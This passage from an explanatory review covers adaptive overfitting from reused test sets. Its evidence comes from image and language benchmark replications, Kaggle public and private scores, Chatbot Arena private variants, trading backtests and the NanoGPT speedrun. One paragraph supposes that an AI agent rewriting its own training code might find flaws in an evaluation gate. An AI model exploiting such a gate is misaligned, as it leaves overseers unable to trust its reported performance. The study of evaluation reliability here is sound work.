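These studies cover between eight and 200 updates, so their results can't be applied directly to a pipeline with thousands. The 75% overall rate in the simulation without a correction corresponds to a 2.7% chance of a false approval per test, if the tests were independent. At that rate, 1,000 modifications would almost certainly include a false approval. It is less clear how much harm a false approval would do, which depends partly on the size of the test set. A model can pass because of a large chance error when there are only 100 test cases, but such errors are about four and a half times smaller with 2,000.

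The corrections that worked for 15 updates can become unusable when there are many more. Suppose the gate with 2,000 examples has to keep the chance of any false pass below 10% over 1,000 submissions with feedback. Dividing that 10% equally among all possible candidates leaves each an error level of about 10^−302. A classifier whose true accuracy is exactly 82% would get all 2,000 examples right with a probability of about 10^−172, which is far above that level, so even a perfect score would not be enough to pass.

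Recycling helps when approvals are frequent, as they were in the simulation of good updates. After an approval, Feng and colleagues gave 80% of the freed budget to the next test, 80% of the remainder to the one after, and so on. After ten failures in a row, the next test would receive less than a ten-millionth of the freed budget. A search in which one candidate in a hundred is good would need a much more even split, which Feng and colleagues did not simulate.

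Budgets that recover over time can still let bad approvals accumulate. A policy that allows 0.2 expected bad approvals per 15 time points could make about 13 over 1,000 time points and stay within its limit. It also needs new labelled data, which at 200 cases per time point would come to 200,000 cases for 1,000 updates.

The simulated developers were also simple. They changed one weight at a time, followed a preset pattern of gains and losses, or retrained the same model on more data. An AI agent that rewrites its own training code might find flaws in a gate faster than any of them, or it might mostly find real improvements. Longer simulations could show how well the approval rules work over thousands of updates, but the number of false passes would still depend on the kind of developer the researchers assumed.

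## Replication studies with new test sets

Simulations do not show how much real developers overfit. In replication studies, researchers take a benchmark that has been reused for years, build a new test set by the original procedure, and compare existing models' scores on the two sets. Developers cannot have tuned those models to the new examples. If reuse has caused overfitting, scores should drop most for the newest models, because their developers had the most past test results to learn from.

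### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 10,000 reserved for testing. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and they replicated the set of 50,000 images that most papers had used both to develop and to test models.

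The creators of CIFAR-10 took their pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. To build a new test set, Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword, then collected unused pictures for the 25 most common keywords in each class, in the original proportions. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), the first report on this work, reports that stealth bombers, for example, make up 0.92% of the old set and 0.94% of the new one. One researcher selected images, as student labellers had done for the original, and a second reviewed the selection. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 2,000 images, and they ran no classifier on them until the set was finished.

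For ImageNet, the researchers downloaded images uploaded to the image-hosting site Flickr around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 images and clicked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who click an image is its *selection frequency*. At least ten workers judged each image, and the grids included some of the original ImageNet images for comparison. For each class, the researchers sampled ten new images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the originals, which gave a test set of 10,000 images.

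Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed in first place, and the best ImageNet model slipped to third. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old, in percentage points:

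- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7
- ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The 95% intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. On both benchmarks, a one-point improvement on the old test set corresponded to an improvement of more than one point on the new one.

### Three parts of the drop

Recht and colleagues divide the difference between a model's old and new scores into three gaps, which add up to the whole drop:

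- The *adaptivity gap* is the old score minus the true score on the old population. It includes any overfitting from reuse.
- The *distribution gap* is the true score on the old population minus the true score on the new one.
- The *generalization gap* is the true score on the new population minus the new score.

The generalization gap is ordinary sampling error, because the models do not depend on the new images. With 10,000 images, this error is unlikely to exceed one percentage point, so it cannot explain an 11-point drop.

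The distribution gap can be large even when replicators follow the original procedure carefully. Recht and colleagues drew three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the main version, 3.2 points below on a set limited to images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points above on a set of the ten most frequently selected images in each class. All three sets had correct labels, but the choice of sampling rule moved average accuracy by about 14 points.

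One model's drop in score on the new test set is not enough to separate the effect of adaptivity from that of distribution shift, so Recht and colleagues compared the drops of older and newer models. If years of tuning had mostly fitted models to the old test images, scores on the new images would have levelled off while scores on the old ones kept rising. Scores on the new images kept rising too, and the researchers conclude that distribution shift is the main cause of the drop.

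### Does a slope above 1 rule out overfitting?

Suppose a share g of each point of measured progress on the old test set is overfitting, and each point of real progress adds u points on the new population. The slope is then u(1 − g). If the two populations are the same, u equals 1 and growing overfitting makes the slope less than 1. But if the new images are harder, u can be greater than 1. With u = 2, the CIFAR-10 slope of 1.69 would mean that 15.5% of the measured progress was overfitting.

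A value near 2 is plausible for CIFAR-10, because the best models had little room left to improve on the old test set and have more on the harder one. Recht and colleagues also fit their data on a scale that allows for this. It converts each accuracy into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. They illustrate this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. In this model, if the new images are harder on average but equally varied, all classifiers fall by the same distance on the scale.

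The last column of the table applies the conversion to some of their results.

| Benchmark and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on the normal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
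| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

On CIFAR-10, the models' drops on the normal (probit) scale are almost equal. A harder test set would therefore produce roughly the observed slope of 1.69 by itself, so the slope is not extra evidence against overfitting. The nearly equal drops are better evidence, because if half a point of the best model's 98.4% accuracy had come from overfitting, its drop should have been about 0.56, roughly two standard errors larger than it was.

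The ImageNet results are a little harder to interpret because the better models lost slightly more accuracy. If the best model had lost only as much as AlexNet, it would have scored about 73.7% on the new images instead of 72.2%. Overfitting could explain the 1.5-point difference, but so could a wider spread of difficulty among the new images, and the sampling error is about one point.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison could miss overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount. Such inflation would not affect rankings, but it could change which models pass a gate.

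To help check this possibility, they divided the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts. They retrained three models on four of the parts plus the official test images, then tested them on the remaining part, holding out each part in turn. A VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts and 93.6% on the official test set. The other two models did slightly better on the five parts than on the official set. If the designers had fitted these models to the official test images, the official scores should have been higher than the others. This comparison doesn't depend on newly collected images, which may differ from the originals, but the designers had also worked with the training images for years, so those were not entirely fresh.

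Another check was for leakage between the training and test sets. About 8% of the original CIFAR-10 test images were near-duplicates of training images, and most models classified nearly all of them correctly. For a model with 93% accuracy, these duplicates raised the original test score by only about 0.6 points, compared with a drop of eight or nine points on the new test set.

### How noisy matching biased the ImageNet replication

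Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to how Recht and colleagues matched selection frequencies to make the two sets comparable. Recht and colleagues had estimated each frequency from only about ten workers.

If seven out of ten workers select an image, the share of all workers who would select it could still be 60% or 80%. The pool from Flickr contained many poor images, while ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs, so seven votes are more likely to overstate that share for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image. After matching, the new images look as recognisable as the old ones but are less so on average, because of the same selection bias that inflates a winning model's score.

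Engstrom and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, then matching on frequencies estimated from n workers per image produces a mixture. A share n/(n + α + β) of the new set has the intended distribution, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set would resemble the pool.

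They then measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas in the original measurements the new images were slightly ahead, at 73% to 71%. The formula also predicts that using fewer workers in the matching step makes the problem worse. When they repeated that step with five workers instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

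Reweighting the new images by the better measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even with 40 workers, the measurements contain some noise. After correcting for it with a statistical model, the researchers estimated the remaining drop at 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. The slope also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09. The corrected slope is no longer evidence that newer models gained more on the new images than on the old, but it isn't evidence of diminishing returns either.

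The remaining 3.6 points could be adaptive overfitting, distribution shift or both. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two, and they suspect that further biases explain some of the gap. For example, the original images had passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones had passed only the later round. If all 3.6 points were overfitting, the effect on a gate would be serious, because a model that scored exactly 82% would have a true accuracy of about 78.4%.

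### The lost MNIST digits

Recht and colleagues suggest that the creators of future benchmarks keep an additional test set hidden for several years. The hidden and public sets would come from the same collection effort, so a new way of collecting data could not explain a difference in accuracy between them. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits from 1994, has such a hidden set by accident. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost.

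Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the missing MNIST test digits from MNIST's source archive. They adjusted their image processing until it reproduced the known training digits almost exactly, then applied it to the missing digits. The table gives error rates for models trained on the original MNIST training set.

| Model | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
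| k-nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

The error rates are consistently a little higher on the recovered MNIST digits, but the ranking of the models is nearly the same. Yadav and Bottou conclude that reusing a test set does cause overfitting, but much less than researchers had feared. The effect could still change a gate's decision. If the gate required an error rate below 1%, LeNet-5 would pass on the official digits and fail on the recovered ones.

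It is less certain that reuse caused the increase. The differences in the table are between 1.3 and 2.9 standard errors. They are all in the same direction, but this adds little evidence because every model was tested on the same official digits, and an easy sample would lower all their error rates. Even k-nearest neighbours does worse on the recovered digits, though its user has little to tune besides the number of neighbours. Half of the official test digits also came from only 48 writers, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

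### Four new test sets for question answering

The same approach works for language. In SQuAD, a 2016 benchmark, a system reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer a question. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues wrote new questions for 48 other articles from the original list, using the text as it stood in mid-2016. They also built test sets from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They ran more than 100 models from the public leaderboard in their original configuration.

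On the new Wikipedia questions, F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, differed from the originals by 1.5 points on average. Scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times questions, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Changing the subject matter therefore affected scores far more than several years of test-set reuse did.

The slope for the new Wikipedia set was 0.92, and a slope below 1 is what we would expect if better models overfit more. The best model, XLNet, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while a much weaker one fell from 77.2 to 76.5. Miller and colleagues see no evidence of adaptive overfitting, because the points lie close to a straight line instead of flattening out at the top. The researchers' own scores support this view more directly. They answered about 1,000 questions per set, and their average also fell, from 95.1 to 92.4. They had not been tuned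 to the old test set, so a likely explanation for XLNet's drop is that the answers in the new set are slightly harder to match.

SQuAD also provides an example of leakage that is easy to tell from reuse. Teams use its public development set heavily to choose between models, yet nearly all models score about as well on the hidden test set as their development scores predict. Three models have test scores far from the predicted values, and their developers had trained them directly on the development questions.

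By 2020, researchers had found little or no adaptive overfitting on four heavily used benchmarks, and papers such as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) had proposed reasons for this result.

### Language models and the GSM1k test

It is hard to rule out that a large language model's training data included the test questions. The model may therefore score lower on new questions only because it had memorised the old ones, even if its developers never used the benchmark to choose between candidates.

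*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) studied GSM8k, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human writers produced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes, other people solved slightly more new problems than old ones. Two language models that either predate GSM8k or were not trained on it scored about the same on both sets.

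Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The drop was systematic in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. GSM1k is too small to measure slight differences, since an accuracy of 80% on its 1,205 problems has a standard error of 1.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the old test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score on the new problems, which suggests some memorisation. But one of the most overfitted models assigned the old text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models' scores dropped little although their training data are known to contain a few GSM8k problems. The researchers suggest that some developers may have trained on very similar problems, or chosen among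 saved versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Only choosing versions this way is overfitting through reuse of a test set, and the comparison can't show how much it contributed.

The GSM1k gap could also come from imperfect matching between the test sets. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the gap would look the same if the new problems were harder in some unmatched way, or if models had learned the surface conventions of GSM8k.

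### Fresh variants of old problems

Later studies often generate new versions of existing problems, which is cheaper than commissioning a new test set. The new versions may be harder for reasons unrelated to overfitting, so a control is important. *VeRA* (2026) created variants of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 16 models scored an average of 14.2 points lower on them than on the originals. As a control, it applied the same process to a less widely used benchmark of similar difficulty. The drop on AIME was 13.2 points larger than the drop on the control, with a 95% interval of 9.9 to 16.4.

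This is good evidence that models benefit from familiarity with well-known problems. It does not separate leakage from reuse, because a widely circulated problem is more likely both to enter training data and to influence which model a developer releases. In *GSM-SEM* (2026), fourteen models did worse on reworded versions of established benchmarks but showed no drop on a benchmark released in November 2025. This result does not separate leakage from reuse either, because older benchmarks have had more time to leak and developers have had more time to tune to them.

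Some reported drops may also be noise. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the GSM-Symbolic comparison, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8k problems, and found a statistically significant drop in 40% of the models tested. Among 14 Gemma, Phi and Mistral models, five had significant drops when tested individually, but only Phi-2, which lost 20 points, still did after a correction for multiple tests.

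Researchers have begun to separate the possible causes of inflated scores. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) divides them into contamination by test samples and "biased overtraining" on the tasks that a benchmark covers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) similarly distinguishes "benchleaking", where test examples enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", where developers optimise for a benchmark without seeing its test examples. Benchmaxxing is broader than adaptive overfitting, since a developer who trains on thousands of similar problems may raise the model's true score on that kind of problem, even if the model is no better at anything else.

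Leakage can sometimes be shown without a new test set. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, then wrote out other test questions with their answers. Across the experiment, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, with the official solutions. Marking all reproduced examples as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. These drops probably overstate how much leakage raised the scores, since a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

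The same paper compares two coding agents on 89 familiar tasks and on altered versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. On a different benchmark, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output also included hidden grading rules absent from its instructions in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Leakage may therefore explain part of its drop on the altered tasks, and some of those tasks may be harder. It is unknown how much of the drop came from repeated selection on test scores.

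### From public benchmarks to an automated gate

The reassuring replications used large test sets, where even heavy selection has little effect. A model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 0.18 points on ImageNet's 50,000 images. If a team picked the best of 10,000 equally good models with independent errors, its score would be about 0.7 points too high, which would be hard to detect with a new test set of 10,000 images. The inflation was 3.4 points on the running gate's 2,000 examples, and it would be more than 12 points on about 150 examples, as in the dashcam campaign. Finding little overfitting on ImageNet therefore doesn't rule out a great deal of it on a small private holdout set.

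The models in these studies are also mostly ones that researchers published, that others found worth using, and whose code or weights remained available. Candidates that scored high by luck and failed in later use are less likely to be among them. A gate, by contrast, promotes a model as soon as it passes, before it has had to perform well anywhere else.

Replications also don't record how many private trials developers ran before publishing each model, or how else they searched, so nobody can calculate from these data how overfitting grows with the number of submissions. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that researchers commonly tune training settings on the test set, but that no earlier study had isolated the effect of doing so on a widely used benchmark.

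The type of feedback may also have changed. Many current benchmarks report scores on several tasks or criteria, which gives developers more information than a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the worst-case effect of this information depends on the number of criteria. If that number is fixed, the required size of the test set grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does without feedback. But if the number of criteria grows logarithmically, the required size can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. The researchers also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks. They argue that the results cast doubt on the common explanation that reuse is safe because developers respond mainly to clear improvements.

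No replication has followed a fixed gate through thousands of automated submissions. A team that runs such a gate could do a cleaner replication than Recht and colleagues did, because it can draw two holdout sets at the same time and keep one hidden, much as Kaggle hides its private scores. The hidden set would need about 6,400 examples, compared with 2,000 in the running gate, to detect a one-point inflation at two standard errors when accuracy is 80%.

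## Records of competitions, leaderboards and trading backtests

Kaggle competition organisers shuffle the test examples, split them into a public and a private part, and release them all without labels. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set but see only their public score until the competition closes. Researchers can then compare the public and private scores to measure how far the public ones were inflated, usually without the distribution shift that complicates comparisons with newly collected test sets.

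### Public and private scores on Kaggle

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The scoring measure was accuracy in 34 competitions, AUC in 40, and one of three others in the remaining 46. The table shows the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions. Its last column covers the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores, where overfitting should be worst.

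| Competition | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples | Top tenth of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Scores nearly equal |
| Allstate purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | Public about 1 point higher |
| TensorFlow speech | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | Private about 1 point higher |
| Cdiscount images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Scores nearly equal |

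In 33 of the 34 accuracy competitions, private scores rose along with public ones instead of levelling off. The average difference between public and private accuracy across all submissions to a competition was usually within two percentage points and was as likely to be negative as positive. A random split should produce such differences, since one part of the data will be slightly easier than the other for every submission.

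The speech competition, with only 3,171 public examples, is the closest of the four to the running gate. The worst-case bound on overfitting for 24,263 pass/fail answers is more than 100 points, so the bound alone cannot rule out any amount of overfitting. If the submissions had been equally good models with 90% accuracy and independent errors, chance would have inflated the best public score by about two points. Yet the top submissions scored slightly higher on the private examples than on the public ones. The public examples may have been harder, which could hide a little overfitting, but a large effect would still have been visible.

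The Allstate result is less reassuring, because a one-point gap between a model's two scores is unlikely to come from the split alone. Accuracy was around 55%, and at that level the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.24 points. The gap is still small, but it would matter for a gate that has to tell 81% from 82%.

Roelofs and colleagues also compared each submission with an idealised model without overfitting. They kept the submission's total number of mistakes fixed, split the test examples at random, and calculated how often the two scores would differ by at least as much as they did. In the four largest competitions, improbably large gaps were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among first submissions, when teams had received the least feedback. This pattern fits mild overfitting. However, this statistical test is very sensitive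 with hundreds of thousands of examples, and it treats submissions as independent although many come from the same software libraries.

### The five exceptions

Five accuracy competitions had unusually large gaps between public and private scores:

- In one, on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random.
- One had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people.
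- One had 90 public examples.
- The other two had 209 and 100 private examples.

Roelofs and colleagues do not count these as adaptive overfitting. With 100 examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four points, so large gaps are expected. In the two competitions with small private sets, the gap also narrowed among the very best submissions, although overfitting should have widened it.

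This is a fair reading of whether well-run competitions overfit, but the exceptions are more relevant to someone with a small private gate. In those cases, public scores were poor guides to private ones, though we cannot tell how much of the gap came from feedback. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, five times as many as the gate in the running example has, but they note that a reliable recommendation needs broader study.

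Entrants have often been more pessimistic. In 2015, Blum and Hardt noted many complaints on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores. This may be partly because entrants watch their ranks. When hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores, small random differences between the public and private parts of the test data can move a team far down the table. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) examined the scores of code submitted through Kaggle's notebooks and found that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though they differ much more in a few competitions.

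Kaggle's counts combine the work of many teams, so each team's search was shorter than the totals. Entrants also had a reason to avoid overfitting, because the hidden score decided who won.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, developers compete for the visible score itself. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A 50-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 57% of the votes between the two.

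Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, see each one's score, and publish only the best. From January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

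The scores of those variants were private, so Singh and colleagues could not measure how much selection had inflated the published scores and simulated the effect instead. In the main text, they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but in a summary in the same paper they report about 100 points from testing only ten.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on the live Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

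The margins of error on the identical copies were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and a 17-point difference between two copies could easily arise by chance. A developer can exploit this variation by testing many variants and picking the one with the highest score. With the same standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average. The 38-point difference between the larger versions is a little over two standard errors of the difference, so part of it was probably real.

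### How much of the gain survives new votes

The site's operators disputed the findings in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They argued that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores varied. By their own calculation, a developer who tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and the gain fades as people vote on the released model. They added that helping developers find their best model is part of a good benchmark's purpose.

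A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while an 11-point gain from 50 variants implies about five. Noise from a few thousand votes cannot account for 27 points, so if the larger estimate is right, the variants must also differ in quality. New votes reduce only the part of a gain that came from luck, and they do so gradually if the old votes stay in the average. After 2,000 new votes, 6.6 of the operators' 11 points would remain.

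The dispute also concerned fairness. Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that the policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time.

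The operators did neither, but they changed how they present the results. They first promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The broader rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, give a preliminary score to any model that people voted on before its release, until enough new votes arrive. If a developer offers early access on the site, the model it later releases must be identical to the one tested. Developers may still test several private variants, and Arena still sends them the results privately.

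New votes do not remove every advantage of repeated testing. Developers receive visitors' prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the model's win rate against a fixed rival rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly.

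LMArena objected that the result does not apply to human votes because an AI judge had scored those 500 prompts. If it does apply, the improvement is real for Arena's visitors and would persist however many of them voted. But it is weak evidence of how the model performs elsewhere, so the problem is closer to distribution shift than to selection bias.

### Trading rules chosen on past prices

Traders can generate candidates even more easily. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) point out in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* that a computer can try millions of variations of a trading rule on the same price history. The variation that does best on that history often does very poorly on other data.

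The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment by how much its returns fluctuate. If a strategy has no skill, its annual Sharpe ratio over y years of data has a standard error of about 1/√y. The best of k independent strategies of this kind therefore has an expected score of

E(k) / √y,

where E(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal errors, as in the calculation for the best of many classifiers. With five years of prices, the best of 45 useless strategies should show a Sharpe ratio of about 1, which many investors would consider respectable. The best of 1,000 should reach about 1.45. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves the general result that trying relatively few configurations is enough for an impressive backtest. It adds that analysts rarely report how many they tried, so investors cannot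 correct for it.

The best-known comparison of backtests with later returns uses algorithms from Quantopian, a website where people wrote trading algorithms and tested them on historical prices. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) measured how 888 of these algorithms performed over at least six months of data that had not been available to the users who wrote them. Users could run as many backtests as they liked and got detailed results every time. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the more its later performance fell short of its backtest results.

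The first finding is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems, because a short follow-up period would produce a weak relationship even without overfitting. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the backtests covered five years, an unbiased backtest would explain only about 6% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratios.

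Markets also change. Other traders may discover the same pattern and trade on it until it is no longer profitable, or a rule that worked while interest rates were falling may fail when they rise. A drop in performance in later months therefore mixes distribution shift with selection bias, as it did for the new ImageNet images. Kaggle's random split avoids this problem, but traders can't rely on a random split because their rules have to work on future data.

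The link with the number of backtests is better evidence of overfitting, because a change in the market should hurt lightly tested algorithms too. But Wiecki and colleagues did not assign the number of backtests at random, so the people who ran the most may have built more fragile rules or started from weaker ideas.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and co-workers devised a check that needs no future data. It estimates the *probability of backtest overfitting*, which is how often the strategy that performs best on one half of the history does worse than the median strategy on the other half.

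Suppose an analyst has tried 1,000 strategies and kept the daily returns of each. The analyst cuts the history into four equal blocks, which gives six ways to choose two blocks for selection and leave two for checking. For each split, the analyst finds the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on the selection blocks and looks up its rank on the other two. If the winner falls in the bottom half in three of the six splits, the estimated probability that a selected strategy will rank in the bottom half on the checking blocks is 50%, which is the expected value when every strategy is equally useless. If one strategy is clearly the best throughout, the estimate is close to zero. In practice, analysts use more blocks, and 16 blocks give 12,870 splits.

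A team with an evaluation gate could do the same without collecting new labels if it had stored which of the 2,000 examples each candidate got right. It would repeatedly split the examples in half at random, pick the best candidate on one half, and check that candidate's rank on the other.

The result would reflect the effect of picking a candidate that scored well by chance, but it could miss adaptive overfitting. If an agent developed its candidates using scores on all 2,000 examples, both halves influenced them, and a candidate that fits the quirks of the whole set will do well on either half. Traders have this problem too, since anyone who designs a trading rule today already knows roughly what prices did over the past decade.

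### A fixed loss target in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed gate as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. A model passes if its validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, is at most 3.28. Everyone uses the same validation text, the first 10,485,760 tokens (words or parts of words) of a fixed set. According to the project's page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024, with later updates), the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two and a half minutes in October 2025. By May 2026, after dozens of failed experiments, djdumpling (2026) and two classmates had submitted a run of 81.2 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the previous record.

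Training the same model twice gives slightly different losses, so a single run that meets the target is weak evidence. Contributors must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. This rule protects against picking a lucky random seed, but it does not adjust for the number of designs a contributor tried first. If someone tests 100 designs that barely miss the target, about one will meet the 1% standard by chance. Rerunning the chosen design with new seeds and counting only those runs would fix this, but the published rule does not explicitly require it.

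The organisers waive the test for changes that affect only the code's efficiency, since these should not affect the loss. Because of this waiver, they missed an error. One contributor's statistical checks showed that records 23 and 24, and very probably 22 and 25, had an average loss of about 3.281, just above the target. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, thinks the likely cause was a change he made while retiming record 21. He let the four records stand because he expected that undoing the change would fix them.

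The significance test also can't detect overfitting to the validation text. New seeds show whether a design reliably reaches 3.28 on those 10.5 million tokens, and a design fitted to them would pass every time. The large size of the set reduces this risk. If the loss on a single token has a standard deviation of about 3 and tokens are independent, the average has a standard error of roughly 0.001. The real figure is higher because neighbouring tokens are related, though rival models trained on the same data share much of that error. Selecting a model that happens to do well on this text probably changes the loss very little, but the four disputed records missed by only about 0.001.

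The closest thing to an outside check came in October 2024, when Jordan and his collaborators scaled the method of that time up to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the original size. They tested it on HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday situations. It matched the older GPT-2 model of that size for $233 of computing, compared with $576 for the baseline. This is good evidence for the early improvements, but most of the later ones are much smaller, and *Modded-NanoGPT* says that some of the techniques are unlikely to work at larger scale.

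Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a related track of the speedrun contest. Contributors to this track may change little besides the training algorithm and its settings, and the entry that needs the fewest training steps wins. The agents saw the loss of every run, and one of them cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Its final design passed the contest's statistical test, but Prime Intellect reports no score on fresh text.

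When the agent later removed components from its best design one at a time, it gained about 20 steps because some of the components it had added were harmful. These may have looked useful by luck when the agent adopted them, or they may have stopped helping once it added others.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

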